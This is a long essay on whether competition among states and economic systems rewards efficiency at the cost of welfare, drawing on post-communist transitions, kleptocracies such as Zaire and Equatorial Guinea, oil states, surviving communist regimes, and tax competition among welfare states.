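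*Transition, Height and Well-Being* (Alícia Adserà and colleagues, 2021) found that people born around the start of the reforms in the early 1990s grew up to be about a centimetre shorter than those born somewhat earlier or later. By the time they were surveyed, however, people who had been infants during the transition were better educated and more satisfied with their lives than comparable people elsewhere.

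Other adults' satisfaction took much longer to recover. Richard Easterlin's *Lost in Transition* (2009) found that average life satisfaction fell and rose with output in the 1990s, but recovered less fully than output did. People became happier with their material living standards and less happy with work, health and family life. For many years, residents of post-communist countries also reported lower satisfaction than people with similar incomes and circumstances elsewhere.

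In *Happiness Convergence in Transition Countries*, Sergei Guriev and Nikita Melnikov (2018) used the Life in Transition Survey and the Gallup World Poll and found that this gap had closed by about 2016. They compared people at similar incomes, so the finding doesn't mean that Bulgarians had become as satisfied as the Swiss. Recovery was also easier where new institutions worked. Among former Soviet countries, Auriat finds faster growth in those that quickly sought membership of the European Union, although these were mostly the Baltic states, which started out richer.

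Efficiency and welfare thus moved together over three or four decades, contrary to what the selection argument predicts. The systems with more market competition ended up with longer lives, taller people and higher consumption. Over five or ten years, however, efficiency and welfare could move independently. East Germans gained years of life while their productivity lagged far behind, and Russians lost years of life during reforms meant to make their economy efficient. The people who bore the early losses did not always share in the later gains. A Russian man who died at 52 in 1994 did not benefit from the recovery, and the 2016 surveys of life satisfaction exclude people like him.

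## Which states survive: the record of kleptocracies and weak states

Most planned economies became market economies within a lifetime, but some states with worse records have lasted. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, income per head fell by more than half under Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled for 31 years, yet the country kept its borders after he fled. Its survival suggests that competition does not reliably remove badly run states.

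### Selection by war and by copying

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states with firms in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them to protect them, so those that neglect their defence get into trouble, and the others copy what works for the strongest. But Waltz noticed that states seldom die. He was willing to bet that a list of states including the Soviet Union and Uganda would outlast a list of companies including Ford and IBM. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, while Uganda, Ford and IBM still exist.

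The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in the Europe of 1500 and about 25 in 1900. That is an average loss of 0.75% a year, roughly a tenth of the rate at which American firms close. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he described how war changed the states that survived. A king who wanted a bigger army needed more tax, so he had to send out officials and bargain with the people who paid it. Some of these bargains led to parliaments and legal rights, so military competition sometimes made rulers treat their subjects better.

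*War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions part of this account, arguing that rulers also compete with rivals at home and so have reason to extract as much as they can even when no foreign army threatens them.

Military strength was also only part of what helped a state survive. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asks why territorial states displaced city-states and leagues of trading cities by about the middle of the seventeenth century, although the cities did very well at first. A league such as the Hansa, a federation of northern European trading towns, had no ruler who could make every member keep a promise, so its treaties were less reliable than a king's. Kings could also standardise coins and weights, which made trade cheaper and helped to pay for wars. Some people defected from the cities to the kings, and others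 copied the kings' institutions. Spruyt claims only that the territorial state did better than its rivals, not that it was the best possible arrangement.

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe apply this reasoning to human welfare in "Anarchy as Architect" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024). They argue that competition between states strongly influences how much states support human flourishing, and that technology determines which kinds of state are competitive. An invention that seems beneficial can therefore make people worse off if it gives unequal states an advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes their conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

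For example, a government that needs millions of riflemen has reason to keep young men healthy and reasonably loyal, so under this theory mass warfare could have spread schools and pensions. That reason weakens if the government can win with a few thousand specialists and expensive machines, and schools and pensions could then be cut back even if rulers want the same things as before.

There is some evidence that military competition pushes states to modernise. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, from two centuries of data, that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, apparently because they fear attack or coercion. But a ruler can acquire modern weapons without modernising the rest of society. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* (Hariri and Wingender, 2024) shows that rulers of developing countries often acquired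 sophisticated arms while their societies were still at an early stage of development, whereas in Western Europe arms and society had modernised together. A ruler who can import weapons doesn't need an educated workforce to build them, and he can use them against his own people.

### How often states die

If competition makes effective institutions mandatory, states without them should suffer. In *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015), J. C. Sharman tests this on the smallest states, which should disappear first if war and economic competition remove weak ones. But micro-states have multiplied since the Second World War. Tuvalu has about 11,000 people and no army, and Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868. Sharman concludes that selection among states is too weak to explain what they look like.

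A small state can be efficient, and Liechtenstein is one of the richest countries in the world. Still, its survival counts against the idea that every state has to match its rivals' armies or disappear.

Tanisha Fazal compiled the most widely used record of state deaths. About a third of the roughly 200 states that existed between 1816 and 2000 had died by 2000, around three-quarters of them violently. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that states between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Power was only tenuously connected with survival. Poland's neighbours divided it up in the eighteenth century, and a well-run Poland in the same place might not have done much better.

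Violent state death virtually stopped after 1945. In *State Death* (Princeton University Press), Fazal credits a norm against conquest backed by the United States, the strongest state. If she is right, that norm weakened selection among states.

*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) challenges this finding. In its data, which cover the developing world, the death rate fell after 1945 only for "territorial contenders", groups that control territory without foreign recognition. The Peace Research Institute Oslo gives Somaliland as an example in its note on Douglas Lemke's study of such groups. The pattern is odd because a norm that protects sovereign states should have helped contenders least. Many of the state deaths before 1945 were in Europe, where Italy and Germany absorbed smaller states and the world wars destroyed others, so the later decline may partly reflect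 the end of those wars.

The norm against conquest may also be weakening. Fazal (2022) recalls in *The Return of Conquest?* that Putin had long denied that Ukraine was a real country before he invaded it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that most UN members rejected Russia's annexations but that the outrage has faded. It repeats Fazal's warning that the norm could suffer a "death of a thousand cuts".

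Weak states in Africa survived more because other states recognised them than because of their own strength. Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg's "Why Africa's Weak States Persist" (1982) distinguishes empirical statehood, which is actual control of people and territory, from juridical statehood, which is recognition by other states. Several African governments, including Chad's and Zaire's, had at times lost control of much of their territory, but none had lost its legal existence. African leaders had agreed in 1964 to keep the borders they inherited from the colonial powers, since nearly all of them had something to lose if borders came into question. When Biafra tried to leave Nigeria in 1967, only five governments recognised it, and it was defeated within three years.

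Recognition is also useful to a ruler at home, because whoever holds the capital can borrow abroad, receive aid, buy weapons and sign mining contracts, even if he governs little beyond it. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) models recognition and the ability to govern as two separate stocks. In each period, two elite blocs choose whether to unify their institutions, and either can block unification. Foreign support for the idea of the state does nothing by itself to make them agree.

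Protection from conquest affected states differently after 1945, depending on whom the government had to satisfy at home. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) finds that democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure by cutting taxes for a time and moving money into social spending, then raised more tax in the long run. Autocracies with strong allies quickly took what they could and failed to build lasting tax systems.

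### Why an unproductive ruler can last

Even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep his subjects productive. Mancur Olson argued this in "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993) by comparing two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who controls an area and expects to stay, takes only part of each harvest so that people will plant again.

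Suppose a country would produce 100 with no tax, and output falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most by taxing at 50%, which gives him half of 50, or 25. He will also build roads, but too few, because he collects only half of any extra output. A road that costs $1 million pays him only if it adds more than $2 million to output. If he expects a coup next year, he will take what he can now, as a roving bandit does.

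Olson's theory explains why a settled dictator might be better than chaos, but not why some dictators stay for decades and still let the roads fall apart. One possible reason is that rebels can use roads too. Suppose a $1 million road would raise output by $3 million and bring the ruler $1.5 million in tax, a gain of $500,000 after construction. If the road also makes his overthrow two percentage points more likely, and staying in power is worth $50 million to him, his expected loss is $1 million, so he doesn't build it. This is inefficient for the economy, but it makes him more likely to stay in power.

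If a dictator steals $1 billion a year and does $5 billion of damage in the process, his citizens could pay him $2 billion a year to retire, and everybody would gain. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining costs little and rights are clear. In "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" (2003), Daron Acemoglu argues that dictators and citizens don't make such deals because nobody can enforce them. Private bargains work because a court can enforce them, but no court stands above the ruler. If he keeps his power, he can take the money and go on stealing, and if he gives up power, the citizens can stop paying. A dictator and his subjects therefore can't escape their trap by signing a contract, as Alexander's fish farmers could.

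Overthrowing a kleptocrat takes cooperation, which he can prevent. "Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule" (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) describes how. For example, two groups might each produce 100 per period, with the ruler taking 60 from each. If both rebel, he falls and each keeps its full 100 from then on. But when one group calls for a rebellion, he offers to exempt the other from tax that period and give it everything the rebels have produced, as long as it stays loyal.

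If the loyal group takes the bribe, it has 200 now and 40 in every later period. It accepts if it values the next period at less than 62.5% of this one. Adding 300 of oil money to the bribe raises that threshold to about 87%. If a period lasts five years, these thresholds mean discounting the future by roughly 9% and 3% a year, so oil lets the ruler buy off fairly patient people. The would-be rebels can foresee the deal and never call for a rebellion, so the ruler exploits both groups without paying anyone. Acemoglu and his colleagues conclude that foreign aid, mineral wealth, low productivity and short-sighted opposition all make kleptocracy more likely.

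### Zaire and Equatorial Guinea

Mobutu Sese Seko seized power in Zaire in November 1965. In 1973 he confiscated foreign-owned farms and businesses and gave them to politicians and friends, many of whom sold off the stock and let the businesses close. Output at the state copper company, the main source of export income, fell by more than 90% between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. Income per head fell by more than half between the mid-1970s and 1997. Life expectancy rose from the low forties to around fifty, mostly before the worst of the economic collapse. Mobutu reportedly told the president of Rwanda, who was fighting an invasion, that he should never have built roads, because his enemies were now driving down them.

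Outsiders kept Mobutu in office when his army could not. Rebels invaded the copper province in 1977 and 1978, and Moroccan, French and Belgian troops drove them out. Western governments valued Mobutu as an ally against the Soviet Union. Erwin Blumenthal, a German banker whom the International Monetary Fund had sent to Zaire's central bank, warned in 1982 that corruption left lenders with no hope of repayment, but the loans continued.

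Most of this support ended with the Cold War. Unpaid soldiers looted the capital in 1991 and again in 1993. In 1996 Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion that crossed the country in seven months against an army that hardly fought, and Mobutu fled in May 1997. The defeat removed only the ruler, so it was not a clear case of selection between states, even though disciplined Rwanda had helped defeat a weak state with about ninety times its area. Rwanda did not annex Zaire, and Mobutu's successor inherited its borders and its seat at the United Nations. The wars that followed killed far more people than Mobutu's neglect had killed in a typical year.

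Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea overthrew his uncle in August 1979 and was still in power 45 years later, without foreign troops to rescue him from rebels. American companies found large oil reserves offshore in the mid-1990s, and income per head rose from a few hundred dollars to well over $10,000 at its peak. Yet a household survey in 2006 classed about three-quarters of the population as poor. Life expectancy around 2010 was under 60, about the average for sub-Saharan Africa, where income per head was far lower. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that, in the years with data, health and education had each received only 2% to 3% of the budget, while most of it went on construction. A French court convicted Obiang's son, who is also vice-president, of embezzlement after investigators found a mansion in Paris and a collection of sports cars.

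Zaire's economy shrank and Equatorial Guinea's grew enormously, but in both countries most people saw little of the mineral income. Olson's stationary bandit looks after his subjects because he lives off what they produce, but neither Mobutu nor Obiang needed his people to be productive. Mobutu paid his supporters with money from copper and foreign loans, and a few thousand oil workers, many of them foreigners, produced nearly everything that Obiang's government could tax.

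### Does oil weaken accountability?

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from abroad as rent, which is income well above the cost of production, and few of its citizens are involved in earning it. The economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the idea to Iran in 1970. In the usual theory, this reverses Tilly's bargain, because a government that doesn't need its people's taxes doesn't have to offer them anything in return. Some writers expect income from AI to have the same effect.

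Michael Ross tested the theory in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, after he accounted for income, religion and region. He found signs that governments used low taxes and high spending to reduce demands for democracy, and oil money to fund larger security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011) that oil states may differ from other states for reasons that predate oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not moving toward democracy in 1930, before it found oil. Using data going back to 1800, they tracked whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on resources. They found no general effect of this kind, and in some tests greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

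In "The Big Oil Change" (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that treating the long data series as one period obscured a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so few dictators could have used it to stay in power. Governments then nationalised the industry as prices soared, and in the later data, oil-rich autocracies were less likely than other autocracies to become democracies.

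The nationalisation argument is persuasive, though it rests on fewer decades and therefore fewer changes of regime. Equatorial Guinea fits it fairly well. Obiang's uncle had already killed or driven out a large part of the population before anyone found oil there, so oil can't have created the dictatorship, but it probably helped the dictatorship last. Norway already had strong parties, courts and newspapers when its oil arrived, and it stayed democratic. Whether rulers share a windfall seems to depend a good deal on who already had the power to remove them when it arrived.

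### How communist states ended or lasted

Believers in strong selection often cite the fall of Soviet communism. The communist states had similar institutions and faced the same richer rivals, but they fared very differently.

| Country | State | Communist rule | Command economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | Joined West Germany in 1990 | Ended | Ended |
| Soviet Union | Split into fifteen states in 1991 | Ended | Ended |
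| China | Survives | Survives | Largely replaced after 1978 |
| Vietnam | Survives | Survives | Largely replaced after 1986 |
| North Korea | Survives | Survives | Survives beside informal markets |
| Cuba | Survives | Survives | Survives, with partial reforms |

Only East Germany was eliminated by a competitor. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans used it to reach West Germany, where they had an automatic right to citizenship. Others demonstrated at home, and Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks. In March 1990 voters chose parties that wanted quick unification, and in October East Germany became part of West Germany. This resembles Spruyt's account, in which people defect to the more successful institution. It also required an unusual neighbour that was much richer, spoke the same language and was willing to take in the whole country.

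The Soviet Union fell apart without losing a war to its rival. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in "Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War" (2000) that economic decline and the cost of the arms race left its leaders little choice but to retreat. Stephen Kotkin argues instead, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), that the system was stagnant but stable, and could have carried on for years if Gorbachev had not tried to reform it. Gorbachev's reforms weakened the party that held the republics together, and nationalist movements then did much to break up the union. A view from RAND, somewhere between these, is that nations fall behind partly because their politics and society no longer let them adapt as competition requires.

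Competition with the West explains fairly well why Soviet leaders wanted reform, but it explains the Soviet collapse less well, because China's leaders faced the same rivals with a much poorer economy and kept control. Inefficiency alone doesn't decide which communist governments fall, since North Korea's has outlasted the Soviet one despite a less efficient economy.

In China and Vietnam, leaders changed the economy before it could bring them down. Vietnam had inflation of several hundred per cent in 1986, when its ruling party began to allow private business and family farming. Both countries' parties copied the markets, foreign investment and export industries of their capitalist neighbours, but not competitive elections. Selection by imitation can thus be quick and raise living standards greatly, but rulers decide what to copy, and they leave out whatever might remove them from power.

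North Korea's government has done almost none of this and has outlived the Soviet Union by more than three decades, despite the gaps in income and height with the South and a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. It has nuclear weapons. China, which doesn't want a collapse on its border, accounts for much of its trade. The government also seals its borders far more tightly than East Germany did in 1989.

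Cuba's government lost its Soviet subsidies in 1991 and survived, later with the help of Venezuelan oil. That help has also ended. In July 2026, The New York Sun's *Cuba's Slow Collapse* described a failing power grid, the loss of the country's oil supply and the departure of nearly a million people in five years. Emigration on that scale helped bring down East Germany, which West Germany was ready to absorb. Cuba has no such neighbour, so emigration can also help its government by removing opponents. *Cuba's Potential Collapse* (Morales, 2026) summarises the researcher Will Freeman's warning in *Foreign Affairs* that both the government and the economy could collapse rapidly.

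American pressure has added to the shortages. *U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition* (Vasquez, 2026) reports that negotiations stalled in the autumn over a demand that President Miguel Díaz-Canel leave office. He was still in office in November, when he acknowledged that people expected his 176 reforms to bring fewer blackouts and more food. He gave no date for either, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Leader Says People Want Fewer Blackouts* (2026). *Cuba, una isla apagada entre dos élites que negocian al filo* (Garbey, 2026) found that at the end of November the government was still trying to placate Trump while people lived with constant power cuts. If the government falls, it will be hard to separate the effects of its own inefficiency from those of the loss of its oil and the pressure from Washington.

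## Regulated capitalism: welfare states and the race to the bottom

Many rich market economies spend a fifth or more of their national income on pensions, health care and benefits, while trading freely with countries that spend far less. If competition selects against costly care for people, the effect should be most visible in these economies, and the big spenders should have fallen behind or cut back.

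### Sinn's prediction

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn makes the best case for this prediction in *The New Systems Competition* (2004). He argues that governments used to watch and copy one another behind fairly closed borders, but now compete for companies, money and people that can leave.

Sinn starts from what he calls the selection principle, which holds that states take on the tasks that private markets do badly. "Selection" here refers to how governments acquire their tasks, not which governments survive. He argues that if states then compete over these tasks as firms would, the original market failure returns in the competition between states. He had worked out the mathematics in *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition* (1997).

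His main example is the welfare state, which he sees as insurance against an unlucky life. Nobody can buy this insurance privately, because by the time people are old enough to sign a contract they know roughly how well they are doing, and the lucky ones would refuse to buy it. A state can make them pay, unless they can emigrate. Suppose several countries each take €10,000 a year from every high earner and pay €10,000 a year to everyone in need. Then one country cuts both the tax and the benefit to €9,900. If 1,000 high earners move in and 1,000 recipients move out, its budget gains €19.8 million a year. Once the neighbours make the same cut, nobody has a reason to move, the gain disappears, and people in need everywhere are €100 a year poorer.

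Infrastructure is his second example. Suppose a road network costs €100 million a year, and each of the 1,000 companies using it adds €40,000 in congestion costs. A country gains from attracting a company at any tax above €40,000, so competition pushes the tax down to that level. The companies then pay €40 million, and residents who can't move pay the other €60 million. The third example is bank supervision. Creditors can't easily judge how risky a bank is. If many of them are foreign, a government that relaxes its rules helps its own banks partly at other countries' expense.

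Defenders of competition between states usually reply that it also disciplines wasteful governments. Sinn agrees that it makes each state better at serving its own interests, but he denies that the combined result is good, just as low production costs are not a real saving when nobody pays for the pollution. He expected the European welfare state to be dismantled gradually, over decades.

He had striking evidence that capital moves to avoid tax. In autumn 1987 Germany announced a 10% tax on interest income. The country went from importing DM 3 billion of long-term capital in the year before to exporting DM 95 billion in the year after. The government repealed the tax four months after introducing it.

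People move too, though less readily. In 2002 Denmark cut benefits for new immigrants from outside the EU by about half and left everyone else's unchanged. Ole Agersnap, Amalie Jensen and Henrik Kleven found in "The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis" (2020) that net immigration fell by about 5,000 people a year and recovered almost exactly when the government reversed the cut. So Sinn's mechanism is real, but Denmark kept its welfare state for Danes and made immigrants bear the cost. Sinn himself recommends a milder version of this policy, in which migrants gain access to benefits only after a delay.

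### Social spending and working hours since 1900

The long-run evidence so far contradicts Sinn. The figures below show public social spending, excluding education, as a percentage of GDP. They come from *Social spending and the welfare state*, by the economic historian Peter Lindert.

| Country | 1910 | 1960 | 1990 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.8 | 13.4 | 24.3 | 31.0 |
| Sweden | 1.0 | 10.8 | 27.2 | 26.3 |
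| Germany | 0.6 | 18.1 | 21.4 | 25.9 |
| United Kingdom | 1.4 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| Japan | 0.2 | 4.1 | 10.9 | 21.3 |
| United States | 0.6 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 19.4 |
| Netherlands | 0.4 | 11.7 | 24.0 | 17.8 |

Before the 1960s, no country spent as much as 20% of GDP on social programmes. The average for members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, was 20% in 2019, according to OECD's *Social spending*. It rose to 23% in the first year of the pandemic and fell back to an estimated 20.5% in 2022. Austria, Finland and France each spent just over 30% in 2024, while Ireland and Mexico spent 15% or less. DREES's *The share of GDP devoted to social protection expenditure rises again* puts social benefits across the EU at 27.3% of GDP in 2024, up 0.6 points in a year. Twenty years earlier, when eight much poorer Eastern European countries joined the EU, Sinn had forecast that welfare states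 would erode and that migrants from those countries would speed up the erosion.

Sweden and the Netherlands did cut social spending in the 1990s, Sweden as part of sweeping economic reforms and the Netherlands by reducing very generous disability payments. The fall in Dutch public spending looks larger than it was, because an older version of the data gives a 2010 figure of 22.1% of GDP, and private social spending added another 11.4% of GDP in 2021.

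Rising totals could still hide falling generosity, because populations have aged. Lindert separates the two with an identity:

pensions as a share of GDP = elderly share of the population × pension per elderly person, relative to GDP per head

In Germany in 2010 this was 20.6% × 0.51, or about 10.5%. If the elderly share rose to 25% and the second term fell to 0.45, Germany would spend more in total, 11.3%, but less on each pensioner relative to average income. Relative to income per working-age adult, support for each elderly person has in fact declined slowly in Germany since 1987 and in Sweden since 1992. But it has risen since 1980 in France, Italy, Portugal and Finland, which belong to the same single market. Ageing and domestic politics explain these different trends better than tax competition does.

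The mix of social spending is also hard to explain by selection for efficiency. In 1910 most rich countries spent more on schools than on all other social programmes together. Since then payments to the elderly have grown the most, although they do less for output than schooling. Voters wanted pensions, and competition did not prevent this growth. Lindert thinks the shift towards the elderly has probably gone too far.

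People in rich countries also work far less than they used to. In long-run estimates by Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, extended with modern data, the average German worker worked about 3,300 hours in 1870 and about 1,350 in 2017. The American figure fell from about 3,100 to about 1,750. Unions and laws on the working day account for some of the fall, and people took some of their rising productivity as free time. Germany's output per hour is close to America's, so its extra free time lowers its total output but has little effect on its efficiency. Lower total output might matter to a finance minister paying for an army, but not to an exporter competing on cost per unit.

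### Does a large welfare state slow growth?

Peter Lindert, who has studied welfare states for decades, finds that they have not lost ground to thriftier rivals. A summary of his 2004 book *Growing Public* in Our World in Data's *Public social expenditure as a share of GDP* (2025) states that "no Darwinian mechanism has punished the welfare states". In 2021, using data on more than twenty countries over fourteen decades, Lindert again found that larger social budgets were not associated with any net loss of GDP, work or skills.

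He calls this the free-lunch puzzle. Part of his explanation is that social budgets combine programmes with different effects. Unemployment pay and some welfare programmes discourage work, but schools make people more productive and public health care keeps them working longer. Countries with large social budgets also tax sensibly. Marginal Revolution's *Is the welfare state good for growth?* (2004) quotes his principle that a bad choice costs more, and more visibly, when the social budget is large. Broad taxes help because the damage a tax does rises roughly with the square of its rate. A 25% tax on everything does damage in proportion to 0.25², or 0.0625. A 50% tax on half of everything raises about the same money but does twice the damage, ½ × 0.5², or 0.125.

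Lindert adds that recessions should bias the data against his argument. If GDP falls from 100 to 95 while unemployment pay raises social spending from 20 to 21, social spending rises from 20% to 22.1% of GDP. Someone comparing that share with GDP might conclude that spending had hurt output, when the recession caused both changes.

His main critics are Bergh and Henrekson, whose *Government Size and Growth* (2011) surveyed seven studies that followed rich countries over time and measured the whole of government, not only its social programmes. Five found a negative correlation between government size and growth. In the most recent studies, annual growth was 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower where government was larger by 10 percentage points of GDP. If the larger government caused the difference, it would be hard to call it a free lunch, because a country that would otherwise have grown 2%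 a year would be 22% to 39% poorer after fifty years.

Bergh and Henrekson warn against treating the correlation as causal, and other economists dispute how consistent the studies are. The critics also have to explain why countries with big governments tend to be rich and why the Nordic countries have grown rather well. Bergh and Henrekson suggest that high trust may let some countries run large governments with little harm to growth, and that others may compensate with market-friendly policies elsewhere. Bergh and Karlsson's *Government size and growth* found some support for the second idea. Countries with big governments had opened up to trade and freed their economies more than average, which seems to have offset part of the harm. The Cato Institute's *How big should our government be* discusses a different weakness in Lindert's evidence, that rising incomes may pay for larger welfare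 states rather than result from them.

The dispute is still open, but even if the critics are right, that would not be enough to establish the selection argument. At their lower estimate of the slowdown in growth, a generous country's economy would take about 140 years to halve relative to that of a rival that spends less, and at their higher estimate about 70. Voters can reasonably accept slower growth in return for security, and creditors do not close a country down for making that choice.

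### Open economies and larger governments

In "Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?" (1998), Dani Rodrik found that across more than a hundred countries, rich and poor, those that traded more relative to GDP had larger governments. Sinn's argument suggests they should have smaller ones. Rodrik's explanation is that voters want government spending as insurance, because a country that depends on exporting copper or cars can lose thousands of jobs when a foreign price falls. The link between trade and government size was strongest where export and import prices varied most.

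Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg replied in "Openness, Country Size and Government" (1998) that small countries trade more and must spread the fixed cost of a parliament or a diplomatic service over fewer taxpayers. That would produce much the same pattern without any insurance. Trade in goods also differs from the movement of capital that worries Sinn. Rodrik himself warned in *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997) that governments may struggle to pay for this insurance once capital can leave.

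### The race in corporate tax

Corporate tax gives the clearest evidence of a race to the bottom. The United States cut its rate from 46% to 34% in 1986, and many countries followed. Sinn reports that by 1992 the average tax burden on American companies' subsidiaries in fifteen European countries had fallen by more than 12 percentage points. According to the Tax Foundation, the average corporate rate across countries worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 24% in the early 2020s.

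Governments seem to have cut corporate tax rates to compete with one another. In "Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?" (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 OECD countries from 1982 to 1999. When other countries cut their headline rates by one percentage point on average, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. Only countries that had removed capital controls reacted this way. Economists giving every government the same advice wouldn't explain that difference. Removing those controls could account for almost the whole fall in rates.

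Even so, OECD countries collected at least as large a share of GDP from corporate tax in the early 2020s as in 1980, because governments abolished deductions as they cut rates, and profits grew. Taxes on labour also rose from 45% to nearly 60% of all tax revenue in the decades before Sinn wrote. Competition seems to have changed who pays for the welfare state more than it changed the welfare state's size.

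Governments have since tried to stop the race by agreement. In 2021 more than 135 states backed a plan under which multinationals with revenue above €750 million pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. Suppose a company books €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The company's home country charges the missing €10 million, and if it doesn't, a backup rule lets other countries collect it. The low rate no longer saves the company anything, so the haven has reason to charge 15% and keep the revenue itself. Unlike the agreement among Ricón's fish farmers, this plan doesn't need everyone to sign or a court to enforce it, because a country that stays out mostly gives up tax revenue to others.

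President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that charged American companies, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. A year later the 147 participating countries and jurisdictions adopted a compromise. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that it exempts groups with American parents from both the home-country charge and the backup rule from 2026, because the United States has its own minimum tax. The American tax pools a company's foreign profits, so tax paid in Germany can offset a zero rate in a haven. But a country can still charge American companies a top-up on profits they book there.

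By January 2026 more than 65 countries had begun to apply the 2021 agreement (CBA Newsroom, *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries*, 2026). Ireland, which built much of its economy on low corporate tax, expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Saudi Arabia will introduce its own top-up tax in January 2027 (Ata, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*, 2026). Developing countries want more say over such rules and are negotiating a separate UN convention (Bajpai, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, 2026). The agreement may halt the race without reversing it, because its 15% floor is far below the rates of 1980.

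### Labour standards and large markets

Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati looked for a similar race in "A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?" (2013), using yearly scores for workers' rights in well over a hundred countries from 1985 to 2002. When standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest where standards were already weak. A government can weaken enforcement without changing its labour code, for example by sending out fewer inspectors. Because the method measures whether countries' standards move together, shared causes such as a regional debt crisis could exaggerate the effect. Improvements could in principle spread the same way.

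David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes how stricter regulations spread. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and car makers complied because they couldn't afford to lose such a large market. Once they were building cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress raised national standards to match California's. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) finds the same pattern in EU rules on chemicals and data protection.

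A car maker can't escape such a rule by moving its factory, because the rule covers every car sold in the market, wherever it was made. But this only works if the market is large and its government wants the rule. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked California's permission for its newest car standards, and the EU has postponed parts of its AI law.

Vogel's mechanism also works better for products than for working conditions. An inspector can test a car's exhaust at the port, but nobody can tell from a shirt whether the factory had fire exits. Governments can address this by having factories inspected. In 1999 the United States offered Cambodia larger quotas for garment exports if its factories treated workers better, and the International Labour Organization checked whether they did. The offer lapsed when the worldwide garment quota system ended in 2005.

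### Do generous countries live off harsher ones?

Even if welfare states keep up, they may depend on countries that are less generous. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier model this possibility in "Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World" (2017). Inventing takes effort that nobody can observe, so a society encourages it by making success pay much better than failure. That produces more inventions but also more inequality and insecurity. Other countries can copy the inventions, which lets them offer their people more protection. Acemoglu and his colleagues call the two arrangements cutthroat and cuddly capitalism.

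Suppose the cutthroat country has an income of 100, the cuddly one has 85, and inventions raise both by 2% a year. If the cuddly country turned cutthroat, its income would eventually be about 18% higher than it otherwise would have been, but its growth would settle back to 2%. Its voters might well prefer security. But if the cutthroat country turned cuddly and world growth slowed to 1.5%, everyone would be 22% poorer after fifty years than they would have been. So in the model, the cuddly country grows as fast as the cutthroat one and faces no pressure to change, but not every country can be cuddly at once.

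The model is coherent, but the evidence that it describes real countries is weak. Sweden spends about as large a share of its GDP on research as the United States. In 2012, Mika Maliranta, Niku Määttänen and Vesa Vihriälä found little evidence that the Nordic countries were less innovative than the United States. Much American innovation began with government-funded research, which doesn't require a thin safety net.

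Protection may even encourage people to take risks, as Sinn points out in his account of the welfare state. In 2002, France began letting unemployed people who started a business keep their claim to benefits if the business failed. Johan Hombert and colleagues found in "Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?" (2020) that many more people started firms, and that the new firms survived and grew about as well as earlier ones. Most were small businesses rather than firms developing frontier technology. Still, a country could combine large rewards for successful founders with good insurance for everybody else. Sweden has moved towards this by abolishing its taxes on inheritance and wealth.

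### Which protections last

Spending on schools and health can survive competition without protection if it makes workers productive enough to cover its cost, because a country that dropped it would lose output. This is true only while production needs people. Product rules in a large market can last even if they raise costs, because companies must obey them or lose the customers. Countries need joint rules for taxes and standards that companies could avoid by moving, and these rules hold best if a country loses money by staying out.

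Pensions fit none of these descriptions, yet they have grown more than any other part of the welfare state. They are funded largely by taxes on wages and purchases, which seldom move abroad, and elderly people vote. Lindert (2018), in *Welfare States*, therefore sees the real threats to the welfare state as demographic and political.

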